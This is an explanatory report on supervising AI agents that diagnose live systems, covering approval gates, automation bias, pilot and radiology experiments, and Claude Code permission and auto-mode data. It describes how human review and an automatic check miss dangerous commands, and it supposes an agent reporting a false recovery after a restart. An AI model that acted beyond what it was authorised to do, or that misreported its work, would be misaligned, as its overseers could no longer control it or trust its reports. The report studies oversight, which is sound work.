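# Human oversight of AI agents that diagnose running systems: who directs the work, who approves the change, and how much to delegate

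## What diagnostic agents do and how people can supervise them

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that reads signals from a running computer system, looks for the cause of a fault, and proposes or makes a change to fix it. Recent agents combine a large language model with tools for searching records, retrieving measurements and, in some set-ups, restarting a server or undoing a software release. They do part of the job of site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. Supervision matters because a wrong change can take down a live service while customers are using it, whereas a wrong diagnosis that no one acts on only wastes reading time.

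Engineers were diagnosing running systems before AI agents were. Monitoring software collects figures from a service, such as how long requests take, how many fail, and how full the memory is, and the programs themselves write logs of what they do. When a figure crosses a limit, an alert goes out. An alert urgent enough to interrupt somebody is called a page, and the engineer who has agreed to answer pages during a given shift is on call. In Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on site reliability, that engineer has to look into the alert, decide whether the problem is real, mitigate it, and find the root cause. To mitigate is to get the service back, for example by a restart or by sending traffic elsewhere, whether or not anyone knows what went wrong. Under the guidelines for a new team in Google's *On-Call*, the engineer limits the harm to users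 before turning to a full repair.

### A payment service that runs out of memory

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that also audits 22 systems of this kind. It gives an example in which the quick repair and the right repair differ. A company releases a new version of its payment service that stores objects in an in-memory cache with no size limit. As memory fills, the program stalls more and more often while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, and the checkout resends its unanswered requests. The repeated requests add traffic, which causes more delay, until the service misses its service-level objective, the performance target its operators set.

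The alert that fires at this point is a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. The release is the root cause, which Zhao and colleagues define as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. Google defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. It also allows an event to have several root causes, so the testing that missed the unlimited cache would probably count too.

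An engineer's two obvious repairs are to restart the servers or to roll back, which means reinstalling the previous version. Restarting empties the servers' memory and speeds up payments, but the cache then starts to fill again. Rolling back removes the condition that caused the fault.

Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling by what each stage produces: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Dividing the work at the points where a person could step in is more useful for supervision, and gives these stages: monitor, investigate, propose, approve, act and verify.

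Google advises monitoring at least latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the service is). In the payment fault, latency, traffic, and saturation all rise, but the rise in traffic is misleading because repeated requests look like a rush of customers. An agent that looked no further would propose adding servers, which would also run the new version and fill up.

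The investigation therefore needs an observation that separates the rival explanations. If memory use has climbed steadily since the release, and only on servers with the new version, a rush of customers cannot explain it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent keep competing hypotheses open, record the evidence for and against each, and request another measurement when the evidence fits more than one. The investigation ends with a proposal, which should state the change, the servers it will affect, the evidence for it and how to undo it. For example, the agent might propose returning the payment service to the previous version, starting with one server and stopping if latency there does not fall. If the set-up requires approval, a person must accept the proposal before the agent or the engineer carries it out.

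Ten minutes after a restart, the latency chart may look as healthy as it would after a rollback, but anyone who checks only latency will close the incident with the fault still in place. Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only when the service is back within its objective and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. For this fault, somebody also has to watch the memory for at least as long as the cache took to fill. A restart is still useful if the rollback takes half an hour to prepare, because it keeps payments going in the meantime, although it also wipes the memory that an engineer might have wanted to inspect.

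### Who directs the work, and how the person supervises

The phrase "human in the loop" tends to merge the question of who directs the investigation with the separate question of who approves the change. In a human-directed workflow, a person starts and steers the investigation, and the agent gathers and analyses evidence on request. In an autonomous-proposal workflow, the agent starts by itself, usually when an alert fires, and presents a finished diagnosis with a proposed change.

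People can supervise an agent actively or passively. Under active supervision, the work cannot continue until a person has judged, steered or decided something. Under passive supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches or gets a notification, and the person can stop it. Ghanem (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security. There, a person "in the loop" approves each action, whereas a person "on the loop" sets limits in advance and can veto while the machine works. Not all sources use these labels the same way, though. Verdantix's *Active Vs. Passive Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), an analyst's blog post, applies "human-in-the-loop" to people who merely could intervene.

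Who starts the work and how people supervise it can be decided separately. In the product description *From Signal to Action*, the network equipment maker Cisco advertises always-on agents that sense issues, investigate them, and "recommend or execute" actions. The agent starts the work in either case, and the customer determines the supervision by choosing whether the agent recommends actions or executes them.

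Zhao and colleagues express supervision as a formal condition. At each moment the agent picks a next step, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person or a decision to stop. If the step is an action, it must belong to the set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. More evidence can make a diagnosis more certain, but it does not enlarge that set. Somebody decides beforehand whether the set includes the rollback of the payment service, and that decision determines whether supervision of the change is passive or active.

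Put together, the two distinctions give four arrangements, and the payment service looks different under each.

When a human directs the agent and actively supervises it, the page wakes the engineer and she opens a session with the agent. She asks it to plot memory against recent releases, then to compare the old version with the new. She chooses a rollback, the agent prepares the command, and nothing runs until she confirms. Payments stay slow throughout, but by the end she has worked through the evidence herself.

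She could also direct the investigation in the same way but delegate the repair. Once she concludes that the release is at fault, she tells the agent to restore the previous version. The agent works through the servers without pausing while she watches the latency chart, ready to press a stop button. This is human direction with passive supervision of the change.

In an autonomous-proposal workflow with active supervision, an alert starts the agent and pages the engineer at the same time. When she reaches her laptop, the agent has already diagnosed the problem and proposed a rollback, which is held at an approval gate until a person accepts or refuses it. This removes much of the delay, but also the time when she would have looked at the evidence without the agent's diagnosis in front of her.

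Without the approval gate, supervision becomes passive. The agent diagnoses the fault, rolls the release back, and sends the engineer a message, which she may read immediately or the next morning. Few customers will have noticed the fault if the diagnosis was right. But if the agent restarts the service instead and then checks only latency, it will report a recovery even though memory is filling up again.

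### How an approval gate becomes passive

An approval gate is by definition active supervision, because the change can't proceed until someone approves it, but that person may approve it without exercising judgment.

Suppose an engineer has accepted all thirty restarts the agent proposed this month, each for a small fault. The agent then proposes restarting the payment service and attaches a latency chart, but no chart of memory by version. She accepts the proposal in four seconds. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and here the agent's good record strengthens it.

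Google's experience with pages supports this. The company found that when pages come too often, employees second-guess, skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The engineers responsible for Bigtable, a storage service at Google, once had so many alerts that they spent significant time looking for the few that mattered, and they answered many pages by rote or not at all. These alerts came from ordinary monitoring software, but an approval request also interrupts someone who must then respond. Google aims for at most two paging incidents per on-call shift, and an agent that requests approval for every small step would quickly exceed that number.

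Ghanem draws a similar conclusion for security work. He argues that approving each action at high volume makes people complacent, and he expects it to catch fewer errors than auditing a sample of actions taken within tight limits. Earlier experiments with automated systems support the claim about complacency, but the comparison with sampling is his own argument, and nobody has tested it on engineers who approve rollbacks. He also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its actions, which gives teams a simple check.

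The human-factors paper *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when others still hold them responsible for the outcome. An engineer who has to approve many of an agent's requests is in this position, since the log records her name next to each restart she approves.

Verdantix calls passive oversight an "illusion of governance" and would not count simply approving a step at a gate as active oversight. It says the person has to shape the result, for instance by editing it, writing down a reason or choosing between alternatives. In the payment service example, the agent would present both the restart and the rollback, and the engineer would have to pick one and explain why. The idea is plausible, but Verdantix gives no data to support it, and people can fill in a required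 text box as mechanically as they click a button.

### What is at stake in a change

Nobody needs the same care for every change. The stakes depend on four things.

The size of the loss is how much damage a wrong change would do where it takes effect, measured here in failed payments. The blast radius is how much of the system and how many users the change can affect, such as one server out of fifty or all fifty. Reversibility is whether somebody can undo the change, and how fast. Ghanem regards it as the most important of his criteria, because a mistake that one can undo is only an expense. It is also easy to misjudge. A rollback may do damage that reinstalling the new version cannot repair if the new version has already written payment records in a format that the old version cannot read.

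The harm from delay, by contrast, is a reason not to wait for a person. Google's examples of response times range from five minutes for a network outage that costs revenue, to thirty minutes for a stuck system that processes customer orders in batches, to working hours for failing backups of a database that has not launched. One Google team aimed for 99.98% availability, which allows roughly 26 minutes of downtime per quarter. If the payment service had that target and were fully down, a fifteen-minute wait for approval would use up more than half of the allowance.

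Ghanem measures time pressure by dividing the time left for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the payment servers will run out of memory in twenty minutes and checking the evidence takes ten, the ratio is two, and there is time for a person to approve the action. With four minutes left, the ratio is 0.4. A person can't review the individual action in time, so the operators must either have authorised the change in advance, within limits, or not let the agent make it at all. Ghanem also considers whether an independent check of the result exists and whether an attacker could tamper with what the machine reads, since both affect how likely an error is to go undetected.

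The payment fault is difficult because both a wrong change and a slow one can lose money. Operators can ease this conflict by rolling back a single server first. That limits the damage from a wrong change, whether or not anyone is awake to approve it, and the result is evidence of how the rollback would affect the other forty-nine servers.

### A separate degree of automation for each stage

The risk varies across the work. An agent does little harm by reading the wrong log, and most of the danger comes from changing the system. It therefore makes little sense to give an agent the same autonomy for everything it does.

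*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper describes these degrees with a ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Steps five and six matter most here. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At step six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. Supervision therefore changes from active to passive at step six, since the computer will act even if the engineer is asleep.

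Applied to the payment service, the model brings out a difference between two arrangements that both end at an approval gate.

| Stage | In the payment service | Human-directed, with a gate | Autonomous-proposal, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Collect memory, latency and release records | Agent fetches what the engineer requests | Agent chooses what to fetch |
| Analyse information | Link the memory growth to the release | Engineer and agent together | Agent |
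| Select a decision | Restart or roll back | Engineer | Agent recommends, engineer accepts or refuses |
| Carry out the action | Reinstall the previous version | Agent, once the engineer confirms | Agent, once the engineer accepts |

The bottom row is nearly the same in both columns, so an organisation that described its oversight by that row alone would report no difference. But what the engineer knows when she reaches the gate depends on the steps in the rows above. If the agent chose the evidence and analysed it, her decision depends on that work, even when the rules reserve the decision for her. This is an example of the observation from which Parasuraman and colleagues began, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* cites research in favour of keeping operators aware of subtasks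 that a machine performs in full.

A single scale of autonomy, such as the one Google uses for its own operations agent, is easier to write into a policy. Zhao and colleagues rank systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, so an agent that reads everything unaided but changes nothing ranks below one that restarts a server under a standing permission. This is a reasonable way to rank danger, but it doesn't measure how much of the thinking the person still does.

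### How common each arrangement is

Figures on actual use are scarce. The most direct ones come from Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, who surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about AI in networking decisions. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports that 1.2% used AI for alerts only, 10% for recommendations only, 60% for recommendations plus automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% for autonomous actions.

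The 60% corresponds roughly to an approval gate, so active supervision is, at least formally, the usual arrangement. The 28.5% covers passive supervision and may also include agents that nobody watches. Laliberte told TechTarget that answers to the question in his earlier research were usually 20% alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous actions. The new survey splits recommendations into two answers, so the comparison is loose, but alerts-only use has nearly disappeared, and that drop is too large for the change in wording to explain. As the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose trust, or the time it takes to validate the technology and get comfortable with it.

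This is an analyst's survey about networking decisions, and a bank's payment engineers might answer differently. The published categories describe what happens after a recommendation is made. They don't separate teams whose engineers start the investigation from teams whose agents do, so the split between human-directed and autonomous-proposal work is unknown.

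## Experiments on whether the person or the machine should propose first

At an approval gate, an engineer usually sees the agent's diagnosis before forming her own. Experimenters have varied this order with airline pilots and radiologists, who also make decisions from incomplete evidence. People who saw the machine's answer first tended to follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Those who judged first were more independent but also missed good advice.

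Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, which human-factors researchers call an error of commission, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, which they call an error of omission. An approval gate mainly risks errors of commission, because it shows a person a specific proposal that they can accept with a click.

### Pilots who received a route and pilots who drew their own

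In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a simulated flight with bad weather ahead and asked what the aircraft should do. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each solved the same four cases using one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the program worked out fuel, arrival time and altitudes. The request version also let pilots set limits on turbulence and rain, and returned the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. These versions roughly match an engineer working without an agent, an engineer directing an agent, and an agent that makes proposals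 without being asked.

In the first case, the program's route ran north of a line of thunderstorms and was sound. Nine of the ten pilots with the request version took it, as did nine of the ten with the automatic version. Only two of the sketching pilots chose it, while six flew farther from the storm. All these routes were acceptable. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg on a close-up map, and seeing how near one leg would come to the storm led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished line on a map of the whole country and accepted it without asking this.

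The second case favoured the computer. A route south of the storm looked attractive but ran into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose it, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind display. Nine pilots with the request version and all ten with the automatic version went north.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the program would give bad advice. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so the automatic version suggested an eastern route through a narrow gap between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the route, and three of the ten with the request version and one of the ten who sketched also chose it.

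Those numbers are small. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least as uneven as four against one would occur about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference. The automatic and request versions differed by only one pilot, so the experiment gives no real evidence that waiting for a request protects anyone. A pilot who asked for a route without turbulence or rain saw the same eastern route that the automatic version displayed unasked, so asking could preserve the pilot's own judgment only if the pilot had formed one first.

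Pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives to the program's route. Nine of the ten worked out more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three with the request version. But several of them generated the better western route, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in its last third, and returned to the program's worse suggestion without looking for its flaws. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

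Layton and colleagues rightly argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a description of this behaviour. People treated the suggestion as the default and held alternatives to a test they never applied to the suggestion itself. An engineer could do the same with the payment service. She might consider a rollback, notice that it would take half an hour to prepare, and return to the agent's proposed restart without asking whether memory would fill up again. Someone reading a log of the charts she opened would still think she had been careful.

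The pilot who sketched his own route and chose the eastern one did so without any suggestion from the machine. He picked each point by its distance from the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. Having people do the work themselves reduces errors caused by the machine's suggestions, but people can still make their own mistakes.

### Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer

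In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order of judgment more directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before they could see the AI's answers and revise their own.

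The researchers judged answers against earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. They deliberately chose images on which those radiologists had often disagreed. The table's comparison of right and wrong advice includes only the findings on which the researchers expected the least disagreement.

| Result | Saw the AI's answer with the image | Judged first |
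|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Finding reported, AI score just below the flag limit | 20% | 25% |
| Finding reported, AI score just above the flag limit | 48% | 40% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

In the top two rows, immediate access to the AI helped a little when the AI was right and hurt a little when it was wrong, as one would expect. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, particularly the four-point difference in the second row.

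The rows about the flag limit are stronger evidence. Scores of 59% and 60% mean practically the same thing about the image, but only the second comes with a red triangle, so a big jump in reported findings between them measures the effect of the flag itself. In Fogliato and colleagues' statistical model, the flag raised the chance of reporting a finding by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw it immediately and by 11 points among those who judged the image first. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred.

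Overall accuracy barely differed, at 91% for those who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who judged first. The AI alone scored 94%. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%. These accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of which workflow is better at catching a rare and serious fault.

The flag's influence also depended on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged a finding that wasn't critical, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they made their own judgment first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. People may look harder when a mistake would be serious, which would help approval gates on dangerous changes. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results,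 so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

Seeing the AI's answer early had another benefit. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its answer from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. The estimates are rough, and some radiologists never wanted a second opinion. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people who see the machine's answer while they are still thinking treat disagreement as a reason to check, whereas people who have already decided tend to dismiss it.

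### A machine that criticises the person's work

In critiquing, the person does the work and the computer comments on it, usually by pointing out a step that looks wrong or a possibility she has missed. She forms the first judgment, as in the workflow where radiologists judged first, but the computer gives her a specific objection, ideally while she can still act on it, rather than a complete answer to compare with her own.

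Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on medical technologists who had to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. This matters before a transfusion because an antibody can attack the donor's blood cells. One group used the system and the other had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed less often, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

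This is good evidence that critiquing is better than no help. It doesn't show that critiquing is better than supplying an answer, because neither group was given one. The probability doesn't measure how many mistakes the system prevented.

For a diagnostic agent, critiquing would mean that the engineer proposes the restart and the agent objects that memory has climbed only on servers running the new version. She can check that objection quickly by opening the chart. The arrangement suits a human-directed workflow, and it could catch the same mistake that an approval gate lets through when the agent proposes the restart.

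Having the engineer propose a diagnosis first and the machine critique it has two obvious limits. Diagnosis can't start until the engineer is awake and at her laptop. And the critic helps only with mistakes it can recognise. If it has no information about a fault, it shows no objection, and the engineer may take the lack of a warning as confirmation and make an error of omission.

Layton and colleagues propose a compromise in which the program offers the best route in each general direction, such as north and south of the storm, and the pilot compares them. They expected that having to choose would make pilots look at the data. Verdantix recommends a similar choice between alternatives. Layton and colleagues did not test the idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the listed options and miss a better one.

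### The out-of-the-loop problem

So far the machine has given an answer and the person has had to judge it. A further difficulty arises when the machine stops working or reaches a fault it can't handle, and a person who has only been watching must take over. She may be slow to notice the failure and to repair it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task that an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, had partly or wholly automated. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding what it implies, and anticipating what will happen next. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the automation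 worked. Endsley and Kiris conclude that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information.

This explanation matters because it applies even to diligent engineers. An engineer may watch every step of an agent's investigation and still know less than if she had chosen the steps. When she decides to compare memory use on the old and new versions, she has a reason for the comparison and an expectation about the result. If the agent displays the chart for her, she can read it without having a reason or an expectation. If the agent then fails halfway through a rollback, she has to work out why it started one.

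On average, the effect grows as the machine takes over more of the work. Researchers describe automation as higher-degree when the machine does more within a stage of the work or covers more stages. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that names a specific critical situation has a higher degree than a general master alarm, and one that also advises on the response has a higher degree still. The degree rises in the same way from a page that reports high latency, to an agent that traces it to a release, to an agent that recommends a rollback.

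A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, ranking the conditions in each by degree of automation and correlating that ranking with performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation +0.51), but to worsen it when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), although four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement.

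One of the two exceptions is *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on intermediate levels of automation as a way of keeping people involved in a dynamic control task. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, so the kind of task and the design of the automation evidently matter too.

Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off in experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action, where the average was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. An agent makes the same move when it goes from concluding "memory is growing only on the new version" to choosing "roll back the release". They recommend keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions if a return to manual work is a serious concern. The recommendation is sensible,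 but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six experiments made this comparison and, judging by the study-by-study values, only two of them appear to have measured a return to manual work.

An approval gate doesn't fully solve this problem, because the agent has already selected an action by the time the engineer reaches the gate. If the gate came after the evidence but before the recommendation, she would have to write down what she would do before seeing the agent's proposal.

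### What judging first costs

The obvious drawback of having the person judge first is the added time, though the amount differed between experiments. Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they had to judge first. Fogliato and colleagues had expected a substantial delay, and they note that individual speeds varied so much that a larger sample might reveal one. The radiologists who judged first spent little time on the AI's answers afterwards, so they may have saved time by neglecting the advice.

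Fogliato and colleagues describe research on "cognitive forcing", a group of techniques for making people think before they see an AI's answer. These include giving help only on request and making the answer slow to load. The techniques improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but decisions took longer. Most such studies used lay participants, not specialists at their own work. They still suggest, unlike the flight-planning results, that help on request can protect judgment. The results may differ because a pilot could request a complete route as his first step, whereas a delay or an extra step gives people time to think before the answer arrives.

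An on-call engineer who spends even ten minutes on an independent diagnosis may use up much of the quarter's permitted downtime. The delay would be worthwhile if the agent were about to do something worse than the outage, but not if it had correctly found a bad release that anyone could roll back.

Judging first can also lead people to reject correct advice. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers. They revised about 5% of the diagnoses where they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures. If an organisation made engineers write a diagnosis before seeing the agent's, they might ignore the agent's in the same way.

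Radiologists who judged first also liked the tool less. Asked whether the AI made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 for the others, even though both groups took about the same time. This matters in practice because engineers who find a procedure pointless will look for ways around it.

Whether independence is worth these drawbacks depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm its errors do. As a rough illustration, seeing the AI's answer immediately raised the radiologists' accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If all errors were equally harmful, immediate advice would be better whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as missing a right one, the AI would have to be right more than 95% of the time. The accuracy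 differences are too uncertain to use these thresholds in practice, but the calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring extra effort only in some cases. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a critical finding could have to write down a reason, or a second radiologist could review the case. A team using a diagnostic agent could similarly reserve independent human diagnosis for changes that are hard to undo or affect many users, and let the agent propose first for the rest. The experiments make this approach reasonable, but none tested it.

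### How far the results apply to on-call engineers

The pilots and radiologists were experts doing a version of their own work, so these results are more useful than those from experiments on students. But they worked in much easier conditions than an engineer at three in the morning. The pilots attended a three-hour session, half of it training, and the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. A tired engineer probably has more reason to accept a ready-made diagnosis, but would also be worse at producing her own. These experiments don't show which effect matters more.

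The machines were different as well. The flight planner drew a line on a map, and the radiology tool gave 33 scores. An agent based on a language model can write a fluent account of the fault, link to logs and answer questions. The engineer then has more to check, which could expose a weak diagnosis, but the extra detail can also make a wrong one more convincing. The radiologists also chose from a fixed list. An engineer investigating a slow payment service has no such list, and the agent's proposal may determine which causes she considers. I expect an early answer to have at least as much influence there, but this is a guess based on the mechanism.

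Engineers can often try a change on a single server first, whereas the pilots in the experiments couldn't test a route between two storms on a small scale. The test result is evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning of either the engineer or the agent, so who proposes first matters less when such a test is possible than when it isn't.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that their parts don't reveal. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. Even for a task as familiar as driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether partial automation changes drivers'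 mental workload or how much they look away from the road.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the numbers to engineers. Four of ten pilots accepted a bad route, but that doesn't mean 40% of engineers will accept a bad rollback. The errors themselves are more likely to carry over, since they don't depend on aircraft or X-rays. People treat a suggestion as the default, and they rarely revise an answer they have committed to. A team could check for both errors in its own incidents by having some engineers record a diagnosis before they see the agent's, while others see the agent's first. Once the real cause is known, the team could compare what each group accepted. Records of how developers approve coding agents' actions are closer to this work than any flight simulator study, although they don't come from controlled experiments.

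## How users of Claude Code approve and interrupt an agent

The most extensive data on how people move from active to passive supervision comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. Coding differs from diagnosing a live service because a programmer can usually test a change before any customer depends on it. Anthropic also studied its own product and offers a feature that replaces approval prompts, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people can do without them.

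At each permission prompt, Claude Code shows the user a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for them to allow or refuse it. These prompts were the default until August 2026, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. In either case, they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared newer and more experienced users who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

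Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Experienced users trust the agent more and also interrupt it more often, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they supervise it. New users read each command before it runs, so they can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they have moved from active to passive supervision, and their interruptions suggest that they are still watching.

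Other explanations are less flattering, and Anthropic lists some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New accounts also started with manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people switching to the setting they would have preferred from the start.

The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusual, because doing so between mid-September and mid-February took about five sessions a day. People who disliked handing work to an agent may have quit long before that, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

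Longer turns could also lead to more interruptions even if users watch no more closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic rated expertise in the task, not experience with the tool. But it shows that experienced users could interrupt more often per turn and still interrupt less often per action.

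### Whether people are still watching

If Anthropic's interpretation is right, users interrupt because they have noticed a mistake. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns. This is some evidence that they are attentive, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

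Anthropic also plots automatic approval and interruptions separately against experience, so the curves don't show whether the users who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users might watch closely while others leave the agent unattended, and the averages would look the same.

Independent evidence supports both interpretations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. These people seem to supervise by means other than the prompt. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Few people like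 to admit carelessness, so the last two figures are probably underestimates.

The same survey suggests that people ration their attention. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be a sensible way to supervise if people could reliably tell which requests deserve a closer look, but someone who skims may not notice a dangerous one.

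*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a user study of planning with language models, found that participants often checked intermediate results early in a session but checked less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. Their trust rose from 3.6 out of 7 before the task to 5.5 during it, though the two ratings aren't quite comparable because the first was about language models in general.

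People who check an agent less as its work improves aren't necessarily being careless. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic used its own model to judge success, and the agent itself was improving during those months.

The February data therefore show that people change how they supervise, but not whether they supervise better. Answering that question would require data on how often users who are watching the agent stop a harmful action in time.

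### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic later tested directly how attentive users are to approval prompts. It published the results in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised.

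Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred deserved refusal.

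Many users have changed their settings so that Claude Code asks for approval less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

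For the direct test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

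| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having reviewers like these testers also review the commands that the check let through would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, since the testers refused only 5% of them, compared with 13.6% overall.

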